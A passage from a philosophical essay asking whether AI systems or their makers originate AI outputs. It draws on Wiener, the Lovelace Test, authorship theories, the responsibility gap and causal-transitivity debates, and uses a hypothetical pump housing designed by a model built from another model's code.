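In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book about cybernetics and religion, Wiener considers the claim that the designer built all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He grants that this is true in one sense, but argues that if Samuel had foreseen all the new habits of his checkers program, he should have had no trouble beating it. Instead, it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel was no checkers expert and could win again after some further instruction, but Wiener insists that the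 period of defeat still counts. He compares it to the contest between God and the Devil in the Book of Job, where the Devil seems to owe all his powers to God, his creator, and yet is a real opponent.

Losing to a program is weaker evidence that the program originated something than Wiener suggests. A player could write down everything they know about checkers and lose to a machine that applied it faster and without lapses of attention. The learned weights are better evidence. The program sets the relative weights of command of the board, mobility and number of pieces from the results of its games, and its programmer may have had no opinion about whether the ratio should be 10:3:2 or 9:4:4.

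The book also describes machines that make other machines. Wiener's example uses a "black box", a device whose workings nobody knows, and a "white box", a set of standard components that can imitate almost any device with the right settings. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into both, multiplies the black box's output by that of each component, and averages each product over time. Each average gives the correct setting for one component. The apparatus can make these adjustments itself, so the white box acquires the black box's pattern of behaviour without any human reading the measurements or learning what the pattern is. The copy can then serve as the model for further copies. Small inaccuracies get passed on, and Wiener thought this could support a kind of evolution by natural selection.

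In the pump case, model A likewise produced model B's training code, and the engineers may never have read it. Wiener's procedure shows that a design can pass from machine to machine without going through a human mind, but not that either machine originated it. Copying a design faithfully is closer to what the courier does in delivering a blueprint, and anything new in Wiener's scheme comes from copying errors. Wiener also did not think this relieved people of responsibility. He thought one motive for admiring machines was the wish to escape personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on a device.

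### The Lovelace Test

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues turned Lovelace's remark into a formal test. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, published in 2001, complained that the Turing test rewards programmers for tricking the judge. They wanted a test that depends on what the machine's designer knows. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets it out, an artificial agent passes if and only if it meets three conditions:

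1. The agent produces some output.
2. The output results from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

The second condition rules out accidents. A computer doesn't pass if a failing memory chip scrambles a drawing into something beautiful. The third condition matters most, and it is meant to exclude the superficial surprises that Turing relied on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Bringsjord and his colleagues considered Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. They argued that computers do things their programmers did not intend only because the programmers were careless or not clever enough, or because the hardware failed.

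Ordinary programs fail the third condition because their programmers can explain what they produce. The programmer of a storytelling program may not have predicted a particular story, but can find the plot outline, the stock of characters and the rule that combined them in the code. Bringsjord told Vice that engineers know basically what to expect from their systems "because it's all mechanical". Riedl reports the criticism that the test is impossible to pass, because anyone with the resources to build the agent could, given enough time, also explain its output, including by working out what data a learning system must have learned from.

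Model B looks like a better candidate. It produces a housing, which satisfies the first condition. Engineers can run it again with the same weights, request and random numbers and get the same housing, so the result was not a fluke. Whether B meets the third condition depends on what counts as an explanation. Its developers can describe the training procedure and record every multiplication that led to the final shape. But nobody can learn from a list of billions of multiplications why there is a rib on the left wall and not on the right. If an explanation has to include such reasons, B may well meet the third condition.

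In a 2020 interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, Bringsjord accepted that neural networks are black boxes and that their developers could say they meet the condition about explanation. He still denied that they pass, because the tasks they learn are mathematically simple. Perfect play in Go has an exact definition, and a known procedure would find it given unlimited time and energy, so AlphaGo's mysterious moves don't count. But nobody has an algorithm for writing a good novel. Bringsjord said a machine that produced the right sort of novel would get his attention, provided someone had checked that it contained no stored passages.

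This effectively adds a fourth condition, which seems too strong, because the existence of a hopelessly slow method for finding something doesn't determine who found it. A program that listed every possible string of symbols and checked each one would eventually find any proof that exists in a given formal system. It might take longer than the age of the universe, but Bringsjord allows unlimited time in the case of Go. By the same reasoning, no human mathematician who found such a proof would have originated it. The pump housing would have no originator either, whoever designed it, if exhaustive search and simulation could in principle reach its shape.

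The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that people originate something almost whenever they talk, because they produce new sentences that suit the situation. If that counts as originating something, Bringsjord and his colleagues have not shown that a computer can't do it.

A more basic problem with the third condition is that failing to explain something does not show where it came from. If researchers worked out next year exactly why B put the rib on the left, B would go from passing the Lovelace Test to failing it, although the housing's origin would not have changed. Explanation does not transfer credit between people either, so a neuroscientist who could trace every step in an architect's brain would not become the author of the architect's courtyard.

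People who deliberately put a feature into a product can usually say that they did and why, so if B's developers are as puzzled by the rib as everyone else, they probably did not put it there. That does not establish that B is the originator, because the rib could still have come from a drawing in the training data or from chance.

### Later versions of the test

Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test avoids the problem by dropping the condition about explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and sets requirements for it, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the task is realistic for an average person. The agent passes if the evaluator judges that the result is of the right type and meets the requirements. The evaluator can then add requirements until the agent fails, and the average number of rounds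 it passes gives a score for comparing systems.

Researchers can run this test, although *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that it takes a massive amount of human intervention. To get a test that can be run, Riedl sets no score at which a system counts as intelligent and requires only work as good as an unskilled person's. More importantly for the dispute about origin, a program could pass even if its author could explain every word it produced.

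Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, moves further from the original idea. She asked 46 master's students in Poland with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell paintings by humans from images made by the AI system DALL-E 2, and to rate how much they liked some of them. The students had trouble telling them apart, and under some conditions did no better than chance. OpenAI, the developer of DALL-E 2, had chosen the AI images to post on social media, so people had already picked out good ones. The result shows that the images could pass for human work, but it doesn't show that DALL-E 2 originated them, because a perfect forgery could pass too.

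### Whatever produced the content

The case for the machine is more convincing when it doesn't rely on surprise or mystery. It can rest on Turing's comparison of a machine to a pupil, if we add that the pupil must have done something to earn the credit. On this view, the originator of an output is whatever produced its content, regardless of who built the producer.

"Produced" has to mean more than "emitted", or a photocopier would originate the page and a die would originate the number it shows. A reasonable definition is that the producer settled something no person had settled, and did so on the basis of how well the result would serve the purpose. The engineer asked for a housing that would hold a certain pressure but didn't specify how to stiffen the walls. If B tried flat walls, found in simulation that they bulged, and added ribs, then B's process selected the ribs because they work.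 A die also settles something people left open, but it does not show a four because four is a good answer. Wiener's white box settles nothing itself, because its settings come from the black box.

The Bernoulli numbers are a harder case, since nobody had worked out the later ones before the engine ran, and the engine's procedure guarantees that they are correct. Lovelace's programmer deserves credit for them because he or she understands the rule, which could be used to justify any digit. B's weights may determine the housing just as strictly, but nobody can use them to justify any of its ribs.

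This view concedes that people supplied the purpose and may have to answer for a burst pump, as the owner answers for the dog's bite. It doesn't require B to have a will, so it avoids Samuel's choice between magic and the denial of human will. It also explains why rival models might return a ribbed housing and a double-walled one for the same request. The models made the difference, unless chance or the training data did.

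The most obvious difficulty is the training data. Published designs by human engineers may account for the ribs almost completely, or only for the general idea that ribs stiffen walls. In the first case, the human engineers originated the ribs. In the second, B is like an architect who has seen many courtyards and gets the credit for thinking of putting one in this particular house. Most real outputs probably fall between these cases, so the credit for a single housing may be divided.

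Natural selection also produces forms that nobody planned, and they persist because they work, so by this standard it originated the bird's wing. Some people will accept that. Anyone who finds it absurd probably thinks an originator must have purposes of its own or understand what it is making, and would want to know whether B meets either condition before crediting it with the ribs.

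## Views that separate origin from responsibility

### Works with no author

The tool argument and the case for the machine both assume that the pump housing has an originator. Some philosophers reject that assumption. Irmak (2024) argues in *Artifacts Without Authors* that generative AI has produced artifacts with no author. If so, not every artifact has an author, although the common description of an artifact as the intentional product of human activity suggests otherwise. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Nawar, who writes about "authorship gaps", also treats such outputs as authorless.

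Whether this is right depends on what authorship requires. Philosophers commonly propose intention and understanding. The engineer who asked for the housing had intentions about the pressure, weight and purpose, but none about the ribs, which the engineer first saw in the finished design. Model B selected the ribs, but on this view it had no intentions and did not understand what a pump is for. Treating the engineer and B as a team doesn't help, because neither intended the ribs.

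This standard can't be too strict, or it would disqualify human authors too. A potter doesn't intend every crack in a glaze, and Pollock presumably didn't plan each splash. If authorship requires only a reasonable amount of intention, an engineer who spends a week revising B's drafts may well qualify, while one who types a single sentence and accepts the result may not. So the view has to be applied to each output separately, and Irmak's thesis requires only that some outputs lack authors.

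Authorless works also raise a puzzle about when they are finished, since a painting is normally finished when the painter decides it is. Trogdon (2024), in *Complete Artworks without Authors*, thinks complete but authorless artworks seem possible, rejects one natural explanation of how they could be, and leaves the puzzle unresolved. The puzzle is less troubling for a pump housing, which is finished once it meets the specification.

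People can be responsible for the consequences of a text that has no author. In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire ordinance that the 35-member city council had adopted. Rosário had entered a 49-word prompt, received a full draft within seconds, and not disclosed where it came from until after the vote. Rabanos and Spaić argue in *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) that cases like this support the view that law doesn't need an intention behind its creation. The councillors did intend to enact the text, which could count against this view, but they did not choose its wording. If the ordinance turns out to be bad, residents will still rightly complain to the council.

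### Shared origin

Another view divides the origin among several contributors. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024) hold in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs* that collectives create generative-AI outputs in the first instance, and that contributors can have stronger or weaker claims to be creators. For the housing, the collective might include the engineer, the developers, the people whose designs were in the training data, the company running the model, and perhaps B itself.

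Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, and that the idea of the solitary author hides this. If they are right, AI has made this dependence harder to ignore. Vlaad proposes a smaller group for some AI-generated images, counting only the developers and the person who wrote the prompt as joint authors.

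Not everyone would include the developers. *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey, reports the argument that developers create only the potential for an output and that the user makes it actual. On this view, crediting the developer would be like holding a knife manufacturer more responsible for a murder than the killer, or giving a painter's teacher the copyright in the painting. The knife comparison works less well for the housing, because someone using a knife decides where to cut, whereas the engineer made the housing actual without deciding where its ribs would go.

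Any theory of shared origin needs a rule for who gets a share. If every but-for cause counts, the electricity company is a part-author of the housing. Content dependence, which counts only contributions that shaped the content of the design, is a better test. The engineer who supplied the pressure figure qualifies, and so may a designer from whose drawings the model learned how ribs stiffen a wall, though that designer's share could be very hard to measure.

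B would probably pass that test too, which is awkward for the tool argument because its conclusion requires humans to be the only candidates. Relatedly, *The Ethics of Generative AI* notes that many writers who deny that an AI system can be an author still offer it a role, such as co-author, that people also ordinarily reserve for humans.

### Giving and asking for reasons

A third view is that the origin of a work can be spread out, but a human must answer for the result. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) accepts that a creative process may run through people, models, data and platforms. But Cao treats authorship as a position in the practice of "giving and asking for reasons", held by someone who can defend the work, respond to challenges, revise or retract it, and bear the consequences.

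Cao reaches this view partly by arguing that a tally of contributions can't identify the author. One person might write dozens of prompts and choose the final version, but only pick from options the system tended to produce anyway. Someone else might delegate most of the execution and still have more influence on the work, by determining its theme, structure and standard of success. Cao therefore separates activities that merely allow a work to exist from judgments that shape it. If a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system's defaults may still have determined nearly everything else about the picture.

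According to Cao, a work belongs to its human creator only if the creator's reasons can develop as the work proceeds, the creator reflects on those changes, and the changes affect what happens next. The creator must also be able to reject the system's direction and start another, and an identifiable person must understand the system well enough to answer for the key choices. Cao adds that these conditions do not fully establish authorship.

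An engineer who accepts B's first draft without much thought fails most of these conditions, but if the housing leaks, the engineer must still explain the decision to install it. So even on Cao's account, being answerable requires less than being an author. *The Decision No One Authored* (2026) similarly argues that in AI-assisted decisions, a person can have the power to override the system, and remain answerable afterwards, without having examined the standards the decision depended on.

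It is less clear why the author has to be human. Asked about a rib, B might reply that the wall bulged without it, and B might withdraw the design when shown an error in the simulation. That looks much like giving reasons. But B can't pay for a flooded basement or lose an engineering licence. The case for a human author therefore seems to depend mostly on the need for someone to bear the consequences. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't establish who came up with the rib.

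In academic publishing, the Committee on Publication Ethics maintains that AI systems cannot be authors of papers because they cannot take responsibility for them. Levy (2024) rejects that requirement in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. If Levy is right, journals could still require a human to vouch for every paper, but they would need a justification other than the meaning of "author".

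### The responsibility gap

All of this assumes that some human can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that sometimes nobody can. He starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and this transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. That would explain why Temam's rule of thumb works for knives.

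Matthias's first example is a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, so society absorbs the loss. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores images of the terrain it crosses and how difficult each crossing was, then uses these records to choose a route. This vehicle also falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the choice of route depended on experience the vehicle gained after landing.

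Matthias describes a similar problem with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting proves expensive. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, so the mistake need not be a defect in the usual sense. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face this gap in responsibility.

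People built the Mars vehicle, launched it and gave it its goal, but Matthias denies that this makes it fair to blame them for the hole. His view is a problem for anyone who infers that people are responsible for an outcome because they started the process.

Several writers have tried to close the responsibility gap or divide it into more manageable problems. Santoni de Sio (2021) distinguishes several kinds of gap and argues that each needs its own treatment. Matthias later suggested in *From coder to creator* (2009) that a notion of "quasi-responsibility" for machines might help. In 2023, he told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling large technology companies and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

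### Machines as supervised agents

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replies that the gap is much smaller than it looks. Like Calderonio, he thinks people who choose to use a dangerous machine they can't predict are responsible for the harm it does. So there would be a gap only if the machine acted independently in some stronger sense, and Nyholm argues that current automated cars and military robots don't.

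He accepts that systems such as self-driving cars act. A self-driving car has basic agency because it pursues a goal using a representation of its surroundings. It also follows traffic rules, and it is a supervised agent because it does both under the authority of people who can stop it, take over or update its software. It isn't a responsible agent because it can't discuss criticism of its conduct and defend or change what it does in response.

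Nyholm compares the car to a small child. A child playing with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, but a child raking leaves on the parent's instructions is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. In another example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. We hold the adult responsible, even though the child carries the gun and does most of the robbing while the adult supervises.

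Two crashes in 2016 show how the supervisor can vary. After a fatal collision involving a Tesla in autopilot mode, the company said the customer was "always in control and responsible". When a Google test car hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. Nyholm thinks each response can make sense, depending on who was supervising the car. To sort out such cases, he asks, among other things, who could have stopped the car, who was best placed to observe it, and whose preferences its driving followed. If a passenger sets the destination while the manufacturer determines how the car gets there, it may be very hard to divide responsibility between them.

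Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that these machines are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with us, because collaborators share an intention, such as going for a walk together. A passenger intends to use the car to get home, while the car needs only the goal of reaching an address. Köhler thinks our use of animals as instruments is a better model. A police dog acts, but its trainer must prepare it properly and warn users of the risks, and its handler must keep it from biting bystanders. Each is responsible for harm that results from failing in their duty.

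Köhler was writing only about responsibility, but his comparison also weakens the tool argument, which holds that tools don't originate anything. A sniffer dog is an instrument of the police, yet it finds the drugs. If an instrument can be an agent, calling B an instrument doesn't settle what B contributed to the housing.

Nyholm and Köhler give good reasons to think that somebody usually has duties towards the people a machine might harm, but their replies don't remove every gap in blame. The lift manufacturer in Matthias's example can correct the software and perhaps compensate the executive, so someone can answer for the delay. But it may still be unfair to blame the company if it took every reasonable precaution. Nyholm also concedes that genuine gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced machines and could no longer stop or update them.

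### Full blame and partial credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that a person can deserve blame just for being careless, but has to put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit. A student who submits an essay that ChatGPT wrote can deserve blame for its false claims but very little credit for its good paragraphs.

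As people hand over more skilled work, the authors expect "achievement gaps", meaning useful results that no human worker can claim as an achievement. Ordinary judgments seem to fit part of this pattern. In a survey experiment across four countries, Earp, Porsdam Mann, Liu and their co-authors found that participants generally gave users more credit for good outputs from a personalised model than from a standard one, while blame for harmful outputs mostly stayed the same.

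It would be odd to congratulate an engineer on the housing's ingenious rib when all they did was type a pressure and a weight limit. Yet the tool argument seems to imply that the engineer deserves full credit as well as full blame. If the engineer originated the housing and B was only an instrument, the engineer should be praised for the rib, just as we praise the sculptor, not the chisel, for a statue.

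A defender could say that the missing credit belongs to other humans, such as B's developers and the designers whose work trained it. Some of it surely does, but the developers may know nothing about pumps and the designers may never have drawn a housing like this one, so their shares probably don't add up to full credit for the rib. The defender could also say that credit rewards effort and has little to do with origin. A person who has a brilliant idea in the shower, without any effort, still originated it.

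The second reply is fair, so the asymmetry can't refute the tool argument by itself. But the reply also removes a common reason for believing the argument. If a careless user can deserve full blame for an output they did nothing to shape, then our blaming humans for what AI systems do is no evidence that humans originated it.

### Whether this changes the subject

These views may not satisfy someone who asked where the ribs came from. That person wanted to know who or what thought of stiffening the wall that way, but was told who should repair the pump. Cao's view is the most open to this objection because it makes being answerable part of what "author" means. The authorless and shared views do address origin, though a critic might say that answering "nobody" or "everybody" avoids the question.

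The reply is that defenders of the tool argument were usually talking about responsibility themselves. Samuel complained about people blaming computers for human failings. Calderonio traces an autonomous weapon back through its start button to a commander who must answer for it, and Hilbert traces intentions through a machine so that courts can divide liability. If their aim is to stop people from using machines to avoid responsibility, duties of supervision and care can achieve it whether a human or B came up with the ribs.

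The reply doesn't work against Lovelace, who was correcting exaggerated ideas about what the Analytical Engine could do. Her claim was about origin, so a rule about who is responsible for the engine's mistakes would neither support nor refute it.

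## Whether the cause of a cause is the cause of the result

According to step 2 of the tool argument, whoever starts a chain of causes causes what comes at its end. The engineers built model A, A's training code produced model B, and B produced the pump housing, so the engineers caused the housing. This assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first also causes the third. Some relations are transitive, such as being taller than someone, but others are not. A friend of your friend, for example, may be a stranger to you.

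Causation usually seems to be transitive. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives the example of a billiards expert who hits one ball into another, which knocks a third into the pocket. We would naturally say that the expert's shot pocketed the third ball. Halpern informally asked colleagues and found that people struggle to think of counterexamples, even after learning that causation isn't transitive.

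David Lewis built transitivity into his theory of causation partly to handle cases like one where a second assassin would have fired if the first had not. The victim's death doesn't depend on the first assassin's shot. But by the time the bullet is in mid-air, the second assassin has already held back, so the death does depend on the bullet being there, and it is there because of the shot. If causation is transitive, the shot caused the death.

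Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, gets the same answer without assuming transitivity. He holds fixed the fact that the second assassin didn't fire. Without the first shot, the victim would then have lived, so that shot was a cause. This removes one of the main theoretical reasons for holding that causation is always transitive.

### The dog bite and the boulder

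The philosopher Michael McDermott published a well-known counterexample in 1995. A right-handed terrorist has to press a button at noon to set off a bomb. Shortly before noon, a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and pressing the button with his left hand caused the explosion. But it would be absurd to say the bite caused the explosion, because without it he would have used his right hand.

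Hitchcock uses three variables to find the fault. *D* is 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. *P* is 0 if the terrorist doesn't press the button, 1 if he uses his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. *E* is 1 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it doesn't. The story then comes down to two rules:

- *P* = 1 + *D*
- *E* = 1 if *P* is 1 or 2, and *E* = 0 if *P* is 0

The bite changes *P* from 1 to 2. The explosion also depends on *P*, but only on whether *P* is 0, and neither value of *D* can make it 0. Each link in the chain is a real dependence, but the bite's change to *P* does not affect the explosion. Hitchcock calls this a "failure of composition".

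The philosopher L. A. Paul has tried to save transitivity by describing the events more finely. On her view, the bite affected which hand pressed the button, but the explosion resulted from the button being pressed at all. Because the bite didn't affect the feature of the press that caused the explosion, the case is no counterexample. Hitchcock replies that we could describe events this way but have no independent need to. Either way, tracing a result back through a chain requires checking that each cause affects the feature that matters to the next link.

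In another counterexample, which Hitchcock takes from an early draft by Ned Hall, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker. The hiker sees it coming, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life.

The fault here is different, because the boulder has two opposing effects on the hiker's survival. It threatens the hiker's life, but it also makes the hiker duck, which removes the threat. These effects cancel out, so the hiker survives whether or not the boulder falls. Halpern gives an everyday example with the same structure. Hot weather raises a person's body temperature, and the rise triggers the body's cooling system, which brings the temperature back to normal. We wouldn't say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature.

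In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens propose that something is not a cause of a result if its failure to happen would also have caused that result. This principle covers both stories. The terrorist sets off the bomb with one hand if the dog bites and with the other if it doesn't, so the bite is no more a cause of the explosion than its absence would have been. They think causation is basically transitive but that this principle sometimes overrides transitivity, which would explain why transitivity is so appealing but has convincing exceptions.

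### Whether AI design chains share the flaw

These counterexamples show that step 2 doesn't hold for every chain, but the chain from the engineers to the housing could still be one of the ordinary cases. Halpern proves that but-for causation carries along a chain under certain conditions. One set of conditions uses default states, meaning how things stand if nobody does anything. If the second item stays in its default state when the first does, and the third stays in its default state when the first two do, then the first is a but-for cause of the third. The billiard balls meet these conditions because they stay where they are if the expert doesn't shoot.

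The pump case also meets them, provided nobody else would have done the engineers' work. If the engineers had done nothing, there would have been no model A, so no model B, and so no housing. If a rival firm would have built the same thing, we can use Hitchcock's method and hold fixed the fact that it didn't. In both cases, the engineers count as a cause of the housing's existence.

It's harder to trace particular features of the housing to particular decisions by the engineers. Suppose they chose to train B in the northern of two identical data centres, and the weights would have been the same in either. Their choice caused the training to happen in the north, and the training led to the ribs, but, as in the dog bite example, the choice did not cause the ribs.

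Or suppose an engineer's typing error puts a fault in B's simulation software, and an automatic check finds and repairs it. The error caused the repair, and the repair made the simulation accurate. But we shouldn't credit the error for the accuracy, any more than we should credit the boulder for the hiker's survival.

A defender of the tool argument could appeal to a different idea of causation. *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern's earlier paper with Judea Pearl, reports Hall's distinction between causation by dependence, which is not transitive, and causation by production, which is. Roughly, one thing produces another if it helps generate it through a connected process. On this view, the engineers helped produce A, and through A and B they helped produce the housing. But a novelist's grandparents also helped produce the novelist, who produced the novel, and nobody thinks the grandparents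 originated the plot. So even if step 2 is true of production, it shows only that the engineers are part of the housing's history, not that they originated it.

### Causes as things we could change

If the housing has many causes, the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail, can help identify what each one contributed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, the basic idea is that changing a cause in the right way would change its effect.

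The "right way" excludes misleading experiments. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving its needle by hand doesn't bring one, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. An experimenter who moves the needle only when the pressure is already falling would still find that storms follow. Woodward therefore sets conditions on what counts as an intervention on *X* to test its effect on *Y*:

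- The intervention must take complete control of *X*, so that the usual causes of *X* no longer affect it.
- It must not affect *Y* except through *X*. Giving patients a pill fails this condition if being given any pill makes them feel better.
- It must not itself result from something that affects *Y* by another route, as the falling air pressure does in the barometer case.
- It must leave the other causes of *Y* as they were.

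The effect of changing *X* from one value to another is then the resulting difference in *Y* when the background circumstances stay the same. For example, if B designs a housing with 4-millimetre walls for one pressure and 7-millimetre walls for double that pressure, and nothing else changes, doubling the requested pressure makes the walls 3 millimetres thicker.

Critics have called this account circular because it uses causal ideas to define an intervention. Woodward accepts that it doesn't reduce causation to something else. But the definition doesn't assume anything about whether *X* causes *Y*, so an experimenter can use it to find out. The account also applies when nobody can carry out the intervention. For example, the Moon causes the tides although nobody can move it.

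By this standard, it is very easy to be a cause. A gardener who fails to water a plant is a cause of its death, because watering would have saved it. Similarly, if the engineer could have banned ribs in the request and didn't, that silence is a cause of the ribs. This may matter if the ribs crack, but failing to forbid them would be a strange reason to credit the engineer with the idea.

### Stability and specificity

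Interventionists also compare causes by how they are connected to their effects. A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it would still hold if background conditions changed. Stability is one form of what *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* calls "invariance". A light switch that works in any weather has a more stable connection to the light than one that fails whenever it rains.

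Specificity is how finely a cause controls its effect. A radio's power switch determines whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial determines which station plays. The dial is more specific because its many positions correspond to many different results. Calcott (2017) explains in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* that biologists similarly distinguish causes that instruct from causes that merely permit. The presence of a single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part, but it acts as a simple switch for a complex process.

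The engineers' decision to build the models is like the power switch. There would be no housing without it, but we can infer almost nothing about the ribs from the fact that they built the models. The request is somewhat more specific, because its pressure and weight limit rule out many designs. B's weights are probably more specific still, since different weights could produce very different housings from the same request.

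Small changes in how the engineers built A might have led to many different housings, so the connection between those changes and the shape could be quite specific. But it is probably very unstable, because the same change to A might produce ribs in one training run and a double wall in another. This is one reason the engineers could not have used such changes to steer B.

This explains how the engineers can be a but-for cause of the housing and still have little control over its shape. To control the shape, they would need to be able to vary something that had a specific and reasonably stable effect on it, and to know what that effect was.

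### An illustration with ten bits

Suppose, for example, that B could return any of 1,024 housings, all equally likely. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Identifying one housing therefore takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Now suppose the engineer's brief can take four equally likely values, and each value restricts B to a different quarter of the housings. Once we know the brief, 256 equally likely housings remain. It takes 8 bits to identify one of 256, so the brief has supplied the other 2:

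information from the brief = 10 bits − 8 bits = 2 bits

Pressing the start button supplies no information about which housing B returns, even though B would return nothing without it. A longer brief could supply more bits. If the brief could take 1,024 values, each picking out a different housing, the engineer would have specified the whole design and B would only have drawn it. The engineer could also supply up to 3 of the remaining 8 bits by asking for eight drafts and choosing one.

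The number of bits doesn't measure importance. The engineer's 2 bits might determine whether the pump works in a hospital or a submarine, while the other 8 determine only the spacing of some bolts. Even so, the brief left 256 possibilities open, so it would be hard to argue that it contained the design.

### Where the other eight bits come from

The 8 bits that the engineer didn't supply may not have come from B. Language models usually choose each fragment of their output partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If B rated all 256 remaining housings equally good and the seed determined which one it produced, the seed would have supplied all 8 bits, and B would not be the originator of the housing.

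The 8 bits could also come from human training data, such as a published drawing that B reproduced. This would support the tool argument's conclusion that the originator is human but undermine its reasoning, because the originator would not be the person who built or started the machine.

Experiments could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could change the seed while keeping the weights and the brief the same. If B kept returning ribs, the seed would not explain them. They could also train another copy of B without any drawings of ribbed housings. If that copy still arrived at ribs after finding in simulation that flat walls bulge, it would be much less plausible that B had merely passed on someone's drawing. The copy might still have learned from human writing that ribs stiffen walls, so the experiment would not remove every human contribution.

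B can also make a real contribution when randomness is involved. Suppose the seed leads to 32 different housings, and B rejects 31 because they leak or bulge in its simulations. The seed supplied the variety, but B identified the good design. An inventor who doodles at random until something looks promising also gets credit for recognising it. A defender of the tool argument can reply that people supplied the simulation and the standard for passing it. B's remaining contribution would then be applying that standard to designs that no person had examined.

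The bit count is good evidence that the brief didn't settle the design, but it can't show whether B is the originator, because it doesn't measure how much B's work is worth. The brief, the seed and B's weights together may determine the housing completely, and a calculation can't produce more information than went into it. By this measure, B's calculation adds nothing, but neither does a mathematician's proof, because the theorem already follows from the axioms.

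### Deery and Nahmias on the source of an action

In 2017 the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias used the interventionist account to define the "causal source" of an action. They were responding to an argument about free will that compares ordinary people with people someone else has designed to act in a certain way. But Tierney and Glick point out in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* that the definition is meant to be general, so we can apply it to the pump.

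Deery and Nahmias hold that the source of a result is the cause with the strongest invariant relation to it. One cause has a stronger relation to the result than another if it meets two conditions:

1. With background conditions held fixed, its relation to the result correctly predicts what would happen under a wider range of interventions on that cause.
2. That relation continues to predict the result across a wider range of changes in background conditions.

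Two or more causes can tie for first place, in which case each is a source.

Suppose a designer wants one exact housing, with six ribs in a particular pattern. She adjusts B's training until it returns that housing, and she would have adjusted it differently if she had wanted a double wall. If the server crashed or an unlucky seed gave the wrong shape, she would run B again or retrain it, so very little could stop her decision from leading to the six ribs. B's choice of ribs has a weaker connection to the result, because without her to rerun B, a server crash could stop that choice from taking effect. The designer is therefore the source of the design, even though B produced the drawing.

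Another designer might only want something that works. Her decision to look for a housing predicts that there will be one, but not that it will have ribs. Whether the finished drawing has ribs or a double wall depends much more closely on the choice B's design process reaches. On this account, B's process is a better candidate than the designer for the source of the ribs. Tierney and Glick report that Deery and Nahmias accept a similar result for people, in which a manipulator who couldn't ensure a particular act is not its source, and the person who acted may be responsible for it.

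But the answer depends on how we describe the result. The designer who wants something that works may still be the source of the fact that the company has a working housing, because if B had failed, she would have tried another model or hired a human. People who disagree about who originated "the housing" may have different facts in mind.

Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism does not imply that perfect prediction is possible in a world with laws like ours. If they are right, a defender of the tool argument cannot infer from a machine's determinism alone that its makers could in principle have predicted everything it would do, and so had complete control over it. The engineers could run B twice with the same seed and use the first run to predict the second, but they would then know the shape only because B had already produced it.

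### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main criticism is that the two conditions, which they call reliability and stability, can favour different causes. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because she could have chosen among many methods and times, and each would have predicted how the victim died. The boss's decision is more stable, because the payment keeps the assassin motivated if it rains or she catches a cold, and the boss can hire someone else if she fails. Deery and Nahmias do not explain how to weigh one condition against the other.

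The designer who wants something that works is in much the same position as the boss. Her determination to get a housing is stable, while B's process makes a finer difference to what the housing is like. If a source must do best on both conditions, the housing may have no source, but if doing best on one is enough, the designer and B are both sources.

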